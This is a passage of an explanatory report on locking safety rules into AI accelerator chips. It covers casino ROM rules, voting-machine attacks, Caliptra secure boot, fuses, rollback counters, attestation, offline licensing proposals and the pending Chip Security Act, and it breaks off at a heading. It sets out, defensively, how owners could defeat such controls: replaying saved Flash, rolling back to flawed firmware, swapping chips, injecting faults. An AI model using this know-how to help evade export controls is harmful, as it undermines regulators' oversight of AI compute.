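| Location of the checking code | Not specified, but code that loads programs into RAM must be on conventional ROM | The code that starts the check must be on conventional ROM | Any location protected from unauthorised alteration |
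| Unused memory | Set to zero | Tested for unexpected contents | Tested for unexpected contents if alterable |
| Record of program changes | None | Last 10 changes | Networked games only |

Other regulators had moved in this direction earlier. Version 2.0 of Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-11* renamed its section on write-once storage and set out rules for both writable and non-writable media. A US federal rule on gaming machines, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 547.13*, permits Flash and other rewritable storage if someone can verify the software on it.

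Nevada's decision is limited evidence that rewritable memory is safe enough for AI accelerators. The Board's stated aims were to modernise its terminology and bring its requirements into line with other national standards, and it did not announce a finding that rewritable memory had become as safe as ROM. Unlike most AI chip owners, casinos also need a licence to operate, and regulators know where their machines are and can inspect them. Regulators cannot inspect an accelerator that a smuggler has moved to an unknown data centre.

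### How an inspector checks a program

An inspector can remove a socketed ROM and read it with separate equipment, so the result does not depend on trusting the machine. This advantage of the old arrangement comes from the socket, which is also the arrangement's main weakness.

Regulators have since looked for ways to check the program without removing anything. Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* describes a port and protocol called GAT (game authentication terminal), which lets an official check the program from outside the locked area. The machine computes a digest of its own programs and reports it. Nevada's 2026 rules also require support for GAT.

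A tampered machine could store the correct digest and repeat it. Nevada's 2016 rules let the inspector choose a key or seed for the calculation, so the correct answer changes each time and can't be prepared in advance. A tampered machine could still produce the correct answer by keeping a clean copy of the approved program and running the calculation on that. Testing unused memory for unexpected data makes such a copy harder to hide. Keeping the code that produces the answer on conventional ROM, as Nevada required in 2016, makes it harder to redirect the calculation to the copy.

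Attestation, in which an accelerator reports what firmware it is running, has the same difficulty. Nobody can remove the processor's internal memory and read it in a separate machine, so the report is only as reliable as the part of the chip that produces it.

### What a read-only chip never guaranteed

Nevada's definition covers a chip only "while installed", so it doesn't address someone removing the chip and fitting another. Casino regulators handled that risk separately, with locks and alarms. The 2000 edition of GLI-11 required a separate door, inside the locked cabinet, for the components that control the game, and a light or alarm when someone opened the machine. Under Nevada's rules, removing the program storage disables play until an attendant clears the error. Security therefore depended on people responding to the alarms as well as on the read-only chip.

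Without those other layers, replacing a chip can be quick. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues studied a voting machine used in New Jersey that stored its vote-counting program in ROM (*Insecurities and Inaccuracies of the Sequoia AVC Advantage 9.00H DRE Voting Machine*, 2008). They found that someone with access to the machine could install a fraudulent program in seven minutes by replacing one socketed chip.

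For an accelerator owner, seven minutes per machine would be cheap. Petrie's threshold for a serious violation is 10,000 chips, and at the same speed the whole job would take

10,000 × 7 minutes = 70,000 minutes, or about 1,170 hours.

Ten technicians on eight-hour shifts could finish in about 15 working days. Soldered chips would take longer. The owner would also need working replacement firmware first, but the developer would only have to write it once. The technicians' labour is a minor expense for a company that owns the data centre, though it is a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to go unnoticed.

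A later study of the same voting machine, *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, 2009), described an attack that did not require replacing or altering the ROM. The AVC Advantage kept its program entirely in ROM, and its hardware could not run instructions from the working memory, where an attacker might place them. The attack changed the outcome of a mock election by using the machine's own instructions in a way its designers had not intended. Read-only memory keeps code, including any flaws, from changing, but it can't ensure that the code behaves correctly when it receives hostile data.

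### Graphics cards and AI accelerators

Graphics cards carried their own start-up code early on. IBM's Enhanced Graphics Adapter, introduced in 1984, stored it in a 16-kilobyte ROM chip on the card. Manufacturers later moved this code, the video BIOS, to rewritable memory, as they had with the PC's main BIOS, but the name "ROM" remained in use. In 2011 Cooper and colleagues still described the firmware on video cards as generally taking the form of "Option ROMs". Their NIST guidelines excluded any of this firmware stored outside the computer's main Flash, so NIST's published advice on graphics firmware came years after its advice on the BIOS.

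By then, owners had shown that they would rewrite this memory to remove a limit. In December 2010 the hardware site TechPowerUp reported that owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 could load the firmware of a more expensive model to switch on processing units that AMD had disabled. The card had a switch between two copies of its firmware, one of them write-protected. This safeguard against accidents also made removing the limit less risky, because owners could recover from a failed attempt. AMD had set the limit to separate two products by price, but a usage limit in unprotected firmware would have been just as easy to remove.

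AI accelerators arrived after rewritable firmware had become normal. Nvidia began selling GPUs purely for computation in 2007, and Google started using its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2015. Administrators can update the firmware of Nvidia's H100 with software alone. The GSP firmware, which usually comes with the driver, is stored on the server's disk until the driver loads it into the GPU at start-up. Write-protecting the card's Flash would leave that firmware just as easy to replace, unless the GPU checked it.

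There is no public evidence that any AI accelerator relied on PROM for its main firmware, so the move from PROM to Flash did not directly weaken these chips. Most of the code in a current accelerator is rewritable, but its boot ROM and fuses are inside the processor, so it may even start from a stronger position than a PC of the 1980s did.

The table sets out what changed for the PCs and gaming machines that did make the move.

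| Attacker | What Flash took away | What designers could keep | What PROM never provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | Certainty that no command could rewrite the program | The same certainty, with a cut write line or a jumper set to block writing; otherwise, signature checks | Protection against flaws in the fixed program |
| Owner with physical access | The need to open every machine and replace a chip | Locks, alarms and inspections, where a regulator could enforce them | A program chip that the owner could not replace |
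| Manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key | The need to deliver a new chip to change a program after sale | A small fixed part, such as a boot ROM, that no update can change | Protection against a bad program installed at the factory |

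## How chips lock rewritable firmware with fuses and signatures

Secure boot is a check a chip makes each time it starts, before it runs any firmware from rewritable memory. The chip runs the firmware only if it finds a valid signature from a key it already trusts.

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, is a good example because its designers publish both its circuits and its code. CHIPS Alliance (2025) wrote its current specification for chips in cloud data centres, including GPUs, and lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. The design takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon and starts in less than 200 milliseconds, so space and delay are weak reasons to leave it out.

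### From power-on to running firmware

At each start, Caliptra loads a package that contains firmware, public keys and signatures. The boot ROM then works through these steps:

1. Power reaches the chip, and Caliptra's processor begins to run the boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. The chip copies the fuse values into registers and locks them, so software cannot alter the copies later.
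2. The boot ROM loads the package into memory inside the chip. The package comes from Flash on the circuit board or from another controller, so all of it is rewritable. Loading it first prevents an attacker from swapping the contents after the check.
3. The boot ROM checks the manufacturer's list of keys. This list, which is part of the package, holds a fingerprint of each key that the manufacturer may use. The ROM computes a 384-bit digest of the list and compares it with the write-once value in the fuses. If anyone has edited the list, the two values differ and the start-up fails.
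4. The boot ROM checks the key that signed this release. The key is in the rewritable package too, but its fingerprint has to match an entry in the list. The ROM also reads a set of write-once bits that show whether the manufacturer has cancelled the key.
5. The boot ROM uses the key to verify the signature. The signature covers a short header, which contains a digest of a table of contents, and the table contains a digest of each piece of firmware. The ROM recomputes them all. Changing a single bit of firmware would change its digest, so one signature on a short header protects the whole rewritable image.
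6. The boot ROM compares the release's version number, which the signature also covers, with a minimum recorded in write-once fuses. If the number is too low, the chip rejects the firmware even though its signature is valid.
7. If every check succeeds, the boot ROM starts the firmware. If one fails, it reports an error and does not run the package. The chip can then try a recovery copy, which has to pass the same checks.

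The manufacturer signs each release twice, using a conventional algorithm and one designed to resist quantum computers. The chip's owner also signs it.

These steps protect Caliptra's own firmware. Safety firmware would probably run elsewhere on the accelerator, and whether Caliptra checks it depends on how the manufacturer uses Caliptra. In what CHIPS Alliance calls subsystem mode, Caliptra's firmware also verifies the rest of the chip's firmware. In passive mode, it only records what the rest of the chip loads, and the manufacturer has to provide the check. A regulator who knows an accelerator contains Caliptra would still have to ask which mode it uses.

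### The fuses behind the check

The table lists the fuse fields that determine which firmware Caliptra accepts. CHIPS Alliance's boot ROM specification gives the size of each field, and its main specification gives when each is written.

| Field | Bits | When someone can write it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's key fingerprint | 384 | In the factory | Which list of keys the chip accepts |
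| Cancelled manufacturer keys | 40 (4 for conventional keys, 36 for quantum-resistant ones) | After sale | One bit cancels one key |
| Minimum firmware version | 128 | After sale | Which older releases the chip refuses |
| Rollback check off | 1 | In the factory or after sale | Whether the chip enforces the minimum |
| Owner's key fingerprint | 384 | After sale | Whose second signature the chip requires |

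The total is 553 bits without the optional owner's field. Other manufacturers use a similar layout. The Microchip security block described earlier has a 384-bit field for its boot key next to its rollback counter.

The fuses restrict nothing until someone programs them. A chip still marked "unprovisioned" will start even if the key list doesn't match the fingerprint, so engineers can test it before choosing the keys. If the owner's field is blank, the chip accepts any owner key in the package. The manufacturer's lock takes effect when the factory writes the fingerprint and moves the chip out of the unprovisioned state.

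### Raising the minimum version after a flaw

Each increase in the minimum version blows one fuse in the 128-bit version field. In one of CHIPS Alliance's examples, version 7 means that bits 0 to 6 have blown. The minimum can therefore rise 128 times over the life of the chip.

Suppose an accelerator's minimum is 7, and its manufacturer learns that version 7 lets an owner skip the licence check. The manufacturer repairs the code and signs version 8. To retire the flawed release, the chip has to blow one more fuse. The lowest eight bits of the field change as follows:

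Minimum 7: 01111111

Minimum 8: 11111111

Before the change, the chip accepts both releases because 7 is not below the minimum. After the change, it permanently rejects version 7, even though that version's signature is valid.

Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, only permanent start-up code may blow these fuses, and only when a signed release specifies it. This prevents malicious software that takes over the running firmware from using them up. For Caliptra's own firmware, the minimum SVN rises automatically when the chip first starts a release with a higher one.

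For some other firmware on the chip, the manufacturer can set the minimum allowed version separately from the version being released. Release 10 might set a minimum of 7, so that an operator can return to 7, 8 or 9 if the new release causes trouble. Data centres value this flexibility, but if version 9 had a flaw in its licence check, an owner could go back to it until a later release raised the minimum. A safety rule would need to require the manufacturer to raise the minimum with each repair.

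Caliptra ties some of its secret keys to the firmware version number, which limits what an attacker gains by loading old firmware that the chip still accepts. The boot ROM derives these keys with a one-way function, so each version can compute the keys for earlier versions but not for later ones. Old firmware therefore cannot read data that newer firmware has encrypted with its own key.

A bigger gap is that an owner who wants to exploit the flaw in version 7 can decline to install version 8. The counter stops a chip from going back to an older release but doesn't make it move to a newer one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, points out that owners could exploit one flawed release indefinitely on any chip they last updated before that release came out. The chip's minimum version would still be low enough to accept it. Something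 else, such as an expiring licence, has to make owners update.

The number of fuses is also limited. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 increases and expects manufacturers to use them sparingly. A manufacturer that raised the minimum every month would use up 64 increases in five years and four months, and all 128 in ten years and eight months. The chip would then keep enforcing the highest minimum, but the manufacturer could no longer retire flawed releases numbered at or above it.

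One fuse bit turns off rollback checks, for manufacturers who handle rollback protection with a separate chip. CHIPS Alliance says that nobody should set this bit on a production device and that the boot ROM should enforce this by checking the chip's lifecycle stage. However, the fuse map in its main specification lists the bit as writable after sale. An accelerator maker that wanted to ensure rollback checks stay on would have to block that write itself.

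### Cancelling a stolen key

A thief who copies the private key that signs firmware can sign a version with no safety rule, and the chip will accept it. Caliptra provides spare keys for this case. Its list has room for four conventional keys, each with a fuse that cancels it. If the first key is stolen, the manufacturer signs its next release with the second key, and the chip blows the fuse for the first. The chip then rejects anything signed with the first key, including the manufacturer's own old releases.

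This can leave a chip without a usable backup. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a set of requirements from an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, recommends updating the recovery copies as part of any key change and activating the new key before cancelling the old one. It also forbids cancelling the last valid key, because the chip could never start again. As a result, a thief who obtained that key could use it for the life of the hardware.

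The same document suggests a way to make theft less likely. The private key that matches the fuses signs only a list of other keys, and those keys sign the firmware. The manufacturer can keep that private key offline and use it only when the list changes.

Cancelling a stolen key works well for an owner who wants protection from the thief, but an owner who is the thief, or the thief's customer, can keep the chip away from any release that would blow the fuse. Chips in storage are also exposed because they still accept the stolen key until their fuses are blown. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal the key if they could persuade an employee of the manufacturer to put a backdoor in a properly signed release. Cancelling keys does not help until someone discovers the backdoor.

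Manufacturers examine faulty chips through a debug port, which can give an engineer direct control of a processor and so bypass the signature check. On a production chip in subsystem mode, Caliptra's boot ROM sends a random number to whoever asks for debug access, and opens the port only if the reply carries valid signatures over that number and the chip's identifier. An approval for one chip therefore doesn't work on another. The chip also erases its secrets before the port opens, so an engineer who gains control cannot use its normal identity. For safety firmware, the holders of the keys that make these signatures are also among the people who could defeat the rule.

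### Keeping changeable code away from the lock

The Open Compute Project's first principle is that "secure boot integrity cannot be compromised by mutable code". Mutable code is code that someone can change, including all firmware in Flash. The code that makes the first check therefore has to be permanent, as does the key or fingerprint it relies on.

This principle is why the chip repeats the check at every start. The PC guidelines in the previous section relied on signed updates. If the code that checks those updates is itself in Flash and has a flaw, an attacker can exploit the flaw to write anything, and the change will survive a restart. The Open Compute Project therefore warns against relying on such firmware-only checks. With secure boot, the attacker may still write to the Flash, but the boot ROM rejects the altered code the next time it loads.

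Secure boot does not protect firmware from attack while the firmware is running. If version 7 has a flaw, the boot ROM will still approve it, and an owner can then exploit the flaw to switch off the rule in memory. The owner has to repeat this after each restart, but a script could automate it. The voting machine that ran its program entirely from ROM had a similar weakness, because its attackers changed the result without changing the program.

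Caliptra relies on other parts of the chip to copy most of its fuse values into its registers. A chip that used changeable firmware for this would also break the principle, because someone who controlled that firmware could supply a different fingerprint. In subsystem mode, permanent code in another boot ROM can do the copying. CHIPS Alliance requires a dedicated circuit to copy the manufacturer's fingerprint in chips that seek certification under the US standard FIPS 140-3.

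Fuses that remain writable after sale also need protection. CHIPS Alliance requires the chip to authorise these writes but leaves the method to the manufacturer. The Open Compute Project describes an attack that exploits a firmware flaw to write a new key into a spare slot and cancel the old one. The attacker would then control the device through its own secure boot.

### Attestation

Secure boot stops bad firmware from running, but an outsider can't see whether it worked. Attestation gives the outsider a signed report of what the chip is running. The Open Compute Project distinguishes secure boot from measured boot, in which the chip records a digest of each piece of code it loads and someone else judges the result.

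Caliptra bases the report on a secret that the factory writes into each chip's fuses and that differs from chip to chip. At start-up, the boot ROM uses the secret to derive an identity key. It then mixes a digest of the first piece of firmware into the derivation to produce a second key for that firmware, so different firmware would receive a different key. The ROM uses the identity key to sign a certificate containing the digest and the second public key. It erases the private identity key before the firmware starts, so the firmware cannot use it to sign a certificate with a different digest.

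The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, so an owner can't answer with an old report. Nevada's inspectors could choose a seed for the same reason.

Caliptra's measurements cover the firmware's code and version, which manufacturer key approved it, the minimum version set in the fuses, whether debug access is open and whether someone has turned off rollback checks. Petrie wanted attestation to show that owners had raised the minimum after installing firmware with a licensing rule, but was unsure whether existing chips reported it. Caliptra's measurements would let a regulator check this.

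Some updates take effect without a restart, so Caliptra also keeps a history in the form of a running digest. Each update combines the old digest with the new measurement. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a device that moves from version A to a flawed version B and then to C. A report of the current firmware would show only C. Firmware can add to the digest but can't remove an entry, so the final value shows that B ran.

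The history resets after a full power cycle. An owner could run version B for a month, cut the power, start version C and then answer a regulator's request with a clean report. Frequent requests would make this harder, and so would raising the minimum to exclude B. A report also has no effect on the chip, so it matters only if someone requests it and can act on a bad result, for example by withholding the next licence.

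### What is public about AI accelerators

Chip makers have published much less about the accelerators they sell than CHIPS Alliance has about Caliptra. A product brief for a version of Nvidia's H100, quoted by Petrie, describes a separate security chip, called the CEC, "implementing code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC checks the contents of the "GPU firmware ROM" before the GPU may start from it.

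This "ROM" is rewritable. NVIDIA's brief for the H100 PCIe card lists the storage for the GPU's start-up firmware as an 8-megabit (one-megabyte) EEPROM, about 15,000 times as large as the 553 bits in Caliptra's fuses. Petrie infers from the brief that the H100 must also have some memory that an attacker can't easily modify, because rollback protection has to store the minimum version somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell from it how many times the minimum can rise or who can write to that memory.

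CHIPS Alliance warns that attackers with physical access and "reasonable skill" can get around a separate security chip, and that a root of trust inside the processor is much harder to defeat. NVIDIA says its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, added a root of trust on the GPU itself, along with measured and attested boot. NVIDIA had started authenticating firmware with the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. The two generations between the V100 and Hopper added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against deliberately induced faults.

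Nvidia describes the V100's check as "AES authentication". AES is a symmetric algorithm, so the same secret key both creates and checks the proof that firmware is genuine. The chip must therefore keep this key secret as well as unchanged, whereas a public key only needs protection from changes. If many chips share the secret key, extracting it from one could let an attacker approve firmware for all of them. The Open Compute Project's requirements avoid this risk by forbidding devices from authenticating firmware with any secret stored on them.

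Before sending data to a rented H100, customers doing confidential work can use attestation to check that the GPU is genuine, that Nvidia has not revoked it and that its signed report matches the firmware they expect. This protects them from the data centre's operator, who has physical control of the chip and could be an attacker. Safety firmware would have to be secure against the same kind of attacker.

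Nvidia also does not support rolling back firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on multi-GPU Hopper boards that use its Secure AI features, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. "Not supported" could mean that a fuse prevents the rollback, as a safety rule would require, or only that Nvidia won't help if it goes wrong. Nvidia discusses secure and trusted boot for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in a white paper.

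A signature check works on code regardless of where it came from, so it can lock firmware even when the owner controls the memory that stores it. For example, the driver loads the firmware for Nvidia's GSP from the server's disk, which the owner controls completely. The open-source Linux driver for Hopper GPUs passes a signature to the GPU's security processor along with the first piece of GSP firmware. Caliptra's subsystem mode is similar, since another controller on the circuit board can send it new firmware at each start. In both cases the owner can supply any file, but only a file with the right signature should run.

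Caliptra may become common in accelerators. CHIPS Alliance says Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products, but does not name particular accelerators.

### Who may change the rule

These mechanisms control who may change the firmware, but not what the new firmware does. Suppose version 8 enforces a licence, and the manufacturer later signs a version 9 that doesn't. The boot ROM will run version 9 because it has a valid signature and a higher version number. If the minimum allowed version then rises to 9, the rollback protection that was meant to preserve the licence rule will prevent the chip from going back to version 8.

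Requiring a second signature can help, depending on who holds the second key. Caliptra requires signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, so an owner cannot remove the manufacturer's rule alone but can refuse to sign an update that tightens it. A designer could instead give the second key to a regulator, so that neither the regulator nor the manufacturer could change the rule without the other.

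Industry practice is moving toward customer control of secure boot. The Open Compute Project wants secure boot to allow a complete transfer of control to the customer, and says that manufacturers' keys "should get completely replaced by customer keys" or become secondary to them. It also forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys. Cloud companies have good reasons to want this, because a supplier's key could otherwise become a way into their servers. For safety firmware, however, it would give control to the party that the rule is meant to restrain. The owner of an accelerator that followed this advice fully could delete the licence check, even if the chip's secure boot were excellent.

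A chip could fuse a digest of one approved firmware image in place of a fingerprint of the key list, using the same 384 bits. Nevada's old casino rules similarly allowed manufacturers to keep a program's digest on a read-only chip. Only the approved image could ever run, no matter who requested a change, so any serious flaw in it would be permanent. Blank slots for the digests of later images would allow repairs, but 128 slots would take 49,152 bits, compared with 128 bits for Caliptra's version counter. The designer would also have to specify who may fill the next slot, usually by requiring a signature.

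## Proposals for locked safety functions on AI chips

To make an accelerator enforce a safety rule, a designer can put the rule in the chip's fixed circuits or boot ROM, in fused settings, in signed firmware, or in a separate processor with its own firmware. The choice determines what stays fixed after the chip is sold and who can still change the rule.

### Four places for a rule

A rule in fixed logic or boot ROM is the hardest to change, because even the manufacturer can change it only in later chips. The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 belongs in this category. If a circuit limits a cluster to 256 linked chips and regulators later decide that 256 is too many, every chip already sold keeps the old limit.

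A fused setting selects one of several behaviours that the designer has already built into the silicon. For example, a blown bit might limit a chip's links to a low speed. The factory could blow that bit only in chips meant for export, so one design could serve several markets. If blowing a bit always tightens a limit, an owner who gains write access to the fuses can only restrict the chip further. Caliptra has a bit that does the opposite, because blowing it turns off rollback checks.

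With signed firmware, the rule remains rewritable, and the fuses fix only which keys and versions the chip accepts. The holder of the signing key can tighten, repair or remove the rule, but the chip's owner cannot do so without that key.

A separate processor would keep the rule away from the code that the owner runs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a component outside the AI chip, perhaps modelled on Intel's Management Engine, a small processor that works alongside the main one in many PCs. Monitoring would then not slow the AI chip down. The designer fixes the separation and the keys that the second processor accepts. Those keys could belong to a regulator, or to several parties who must approve each update together, so the accelerator's manufacturer need not be able to change the rule.

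O'Gara and colleagues think that such a processor might need only the AI chip's performance counters, but that it might instead have to inspect the chip's working memory. Inspecting the memory would put more of the customer's data at risk and give attackers more to attack. An owner could also try to disconnect the processor or replace it with a more permissive one. One defence is component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

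### How an offline licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed public design for the signed-firmware option. The design is a minimal version of "offline licensing", in which a chip checks its licence without a live connection to the regulator. Petrie wanted a design that a manufacturer could deliver within a year, ideally as an update to chips already in use.

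The licence is a small file with three main entries:

- the ID of the one chip that may use it
- a licence ID, which is higher for each new licence
- an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's circuits

The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An accelerator could plausibly run at one to two billion cycles per second, so this would last about 6 to 12 days.

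Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and because every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them for signs of tampering. The measure is crude, since a chip running a small job uses up its licence as fast as one training a frontier model, but it is enough for a design that is only meant to switch chips on or off.

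After secure boot has approved the firmware, the firmware checks the chip's non-volatile memory for a valid licence. The licence's chip ID must match the chip's own, and its licence ID must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. The allowance must be reasonable (for example, not negative), and the signature must be valid under the regulator's public key.

Petrie stores that public key in the firmware. The manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops an owner from replacing the key, but the manufacturer could replace it in any update, so the regulator would have to trust the manufacturer. Storing the key in unmodifiable memory, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend, would stop the manufacturer from replacing it, though the manufacturer could still sign firmware that skips the check.

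If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computation. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used and then adds the allowance to a meter. It records the ID first because otherwise an owner who could block the recording step might run the chip and then use the same licence again.

The meter then counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Owners can load several licences in advance, so a long training run doesn't have to stop each time one runs out. The chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off.

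An owner could attack the meter or the halt instead of the licence. Petrie suggests taking several meter readings and cancelling the rest of the allowance if they disagree. The designer could tie the comparison between meter and allowance to operations the chip has to perform often, so that owners can't easily avoid it. Petrie has no general defence for the halt, because protecting it would depend on how the manufacturer builds it.

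### Why the chip has to remember used licences

An owner who could keep reusing one licence would never need another. The licence's signature doesn't prevent this, because it remains valid after the first use. The chip therefore needs a record of which licences it has used, and the owner must not be able to rewrite that record.

Ordinary Flash is a poor place to store the record of the last licence used, because the owner can restore an old copy. Suppose licence 4 was the last one used. The owner copies the Flash, uses licence 5, and later writes the old copy back. The chip again reads licence 4 as the last one used and accepts licence 5 a second time. Signing the record would stop the owner from making up a number, but it wouldn't prevent this replay attack, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

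Petrie's preferred solution is to count licences in unused eFuses, the same way the chip counts firmware versions. After licence 5, the chip has blown a fifth fuse, and the owner can't undo this by writing to the memory. The design already depends on such fuses, because an owner who could reset the version counter could load old firmware with no licence check. Keeping the licence record in the same kind of memory therefore adds little new risk.

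The disadvantage is the lack of space. Petrie guesses that a chip might have "10s or 100s of unused bits", and could not tell from Nvidia's public documents how many the H100 has. Each licence uses at least one bit. No clever encoding can avoid this, because the record has to change with every licence and the only possible change is to blow another fuse. With 100 free bits:

100 bits ÷ 52 weekly licences per year ≈ 1.9 years

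100 bits ÷ 12 monthly licences per year ≈ 8.3 years

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of bits and for quarterly licences.

| Free bits | Weekly licences | Monthly licences | Quarterly licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 years | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 8.3 years | 25 years |
| 200 | 3.8 years | 16.7 years | 50 years |

O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years. To last that long, a chip with 100 free bits would need licences of at least 11 days, and one with 20 would need licences of about 55 days. Petrie suggests larger allowances for this reason. But a larger allowance lets a stolen chip run for longer and delays the effect of a regulator's decision to stop issuing licences.

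These figures assume that the chip never loses power. A restart discards the rest of the current licence, so it uses up another bit. A chip with monthly licences that lost power once a week would use 52 bits a year, and its 100 bits would last 1.9 years instead of 8.3. The designer also has to decide what happens when the bits run out. The safe choice is for the chip to stop permanently, but the owner would then lose an expensive accelerator that still works.

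A record of used licences does not prevent an owner from saving up unused ones. If a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, some owners might still have months of them in reserve. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences for a chip, the regulator ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock to the chip so that licences can expire on a set date.

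### A new authorisation at every start

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes an alternative that needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it if the chip is on its approved list. The chip checks the signature and the random data, then runs for a set number of operations before it must generate a new request. The chip rejects old replies because their random data doesn't match the current request.

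This removes the limit on the number of licences. It also makes stockpiling much harder, because the regulator can't sign a request that the chip has not yet made. The chip needs a reliable source of random numbers, though, because an old reply would work again if an owner could make the chip repeat a request.

The main drawback is that the chip depends on the regulator every time it starts. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the regulator would have to answer 100,000 requests before the whole site could work again. Software could automate the answers, but a fault in the regulator's system would keep approved customers offline. Data centres that isolate their machines from the internet for security would also need a way to pass messages in and out. A stored licence avoids these problems, which is probably why Petrie treats fresh authorisation as a fallback.

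### Flash inside a protected enclosure

Another option is to keep using Flash but prevent the owner from accessing it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting standard Flash inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply to prevent fault injection, in which attackers disturb the power to cause an error at a moment useful to them. Ideally, only one trusted part of the chip could read or write this memory, either because the data is encrypted or because nothing else is connected to it.

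Encryption alone would not prevent replay attacks, because the chip could still read an old encrypted copy that the owner had put back. That protection has to come from the enclosure. The restriction on which part of the chip can write to the Flash is meant to stop attackers who have only software access.

Protected Flash could record far more licences than a few hundred fuses can. It could also save the meter's record of the remaining allowance, so the owner would no longer lose the rest of a licence in a power cut. Unprotected Flash can't safely store the remaining allowance, even if fuses count the licences, because an owner could keep restoring the current licence's full allowance and would never need the next one.

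Flash memory wears out, but careful design can manage this. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a chip that saves a usage counter once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. A block that survives 10,000 erasures would last less than 14 months if the chip erased it for every save. If the chip wrote 64 eight-byte readings into a 512-byte block before erasing it, the same block would last about 73 years.

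The chip could also lose up to an hour of recorded use if the power is cut between saves. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that powers one last save, and also rounding the counter up each time the chip starts. With hourly saves, adding an hour at every start would keep owners from ever gaining by cutting the power.

Fuses still seem the better choice for a simple licence counter because they do not need a special enclosure. The security of protected Flash depends entirely on the enclosure, and an owner who opened it without triggering a response could restore any earlier record.

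### What exists and what is only proposed

Manufacturers already sell most of the components these designs need, but for other purposes. The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use.

| Component | Already in products | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
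| Fixed logic or boot ROM | Boot ROMs that start the signature check | An off-switch wired into an AI chip |
| Fuses | Key fingerprints and firmware version counters | A counter for used licences |
| Signed firmware | Signature checks and rollback protection on Nvidia's H100 | Firmware that halts a chip without a regulator's licence |
| Separate processor | Intel's Management Engine | A processor that enforces safety rules on an accelerator |
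| Usage meter | Performance counters that users can reset | A meter that users cannot reset |
| Protected memory | Security modules that delete their keys after tampering | An enclosure that protects an accelerator's memory and still lets heat out |

In 2024 Petrie, who had no access to the chips' internal designs, roughly estimated that a manufacturer could build a firmware-only prototype in three months and a more robust version in six, while a hardware version would take two to four years. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues still described research on hardware licensing for AI as "nascent". By December 2026 there was no public sign that any manufacturer had released an accelerator that halts without a regulator's licence.

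Installing the firmware on chips already sold may be harder than writing it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law, or make it a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on a large cloud company that expects to buy more chips, but not on smugglers, who have no warranty and don't apply for approval.

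Petrie would have a regulator decide whether to issue licences, because a manufacturer might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The manufacturer could still deliver approved licences through its existing servers. Outside researchers would test the system before its release, and the manufacturer would pay people who privately reported flaws.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

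No US law required any of these locks in early December 2026. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and were still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the bill's final text that month.

Under the committee version that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act became law to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. It would not have to stop the chip from working, so a firmware licence would go well beyond what the act requires.

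The act also limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. A new hardware design might take two to four years, so this limit favours software, firmware and inspections over new circuits. Commerce would choose from about four options, one of which is inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, which would give a dishonest owner time to move chips.

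Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes the strictest option as a ping-based mechanism that would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a ping, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

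Narrowing a chip's location further requires assuming typical internet delays, so an owner with an unusually fast private connection could make the chip seem closer than it is. O'Gara and colleagues recommend taking many measurements from many servers. Slow replies are less of a problem because the regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there.

Location checks also depend on a private key that the owner cannot read, and write-once memory does not keep that key secret. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating the key on the chip so that no copy ever exists elsewhere.

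The federal government is meanwhile relying on legal controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on AI chip sales to data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It requires new export licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes exporters and data centres investigate who owns or controls their customers. An export licence is legal permission to ship a chip and, unlike Petrie's digital licence, has no effect on the chip once a buyer has it.

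### Nvidia's public position

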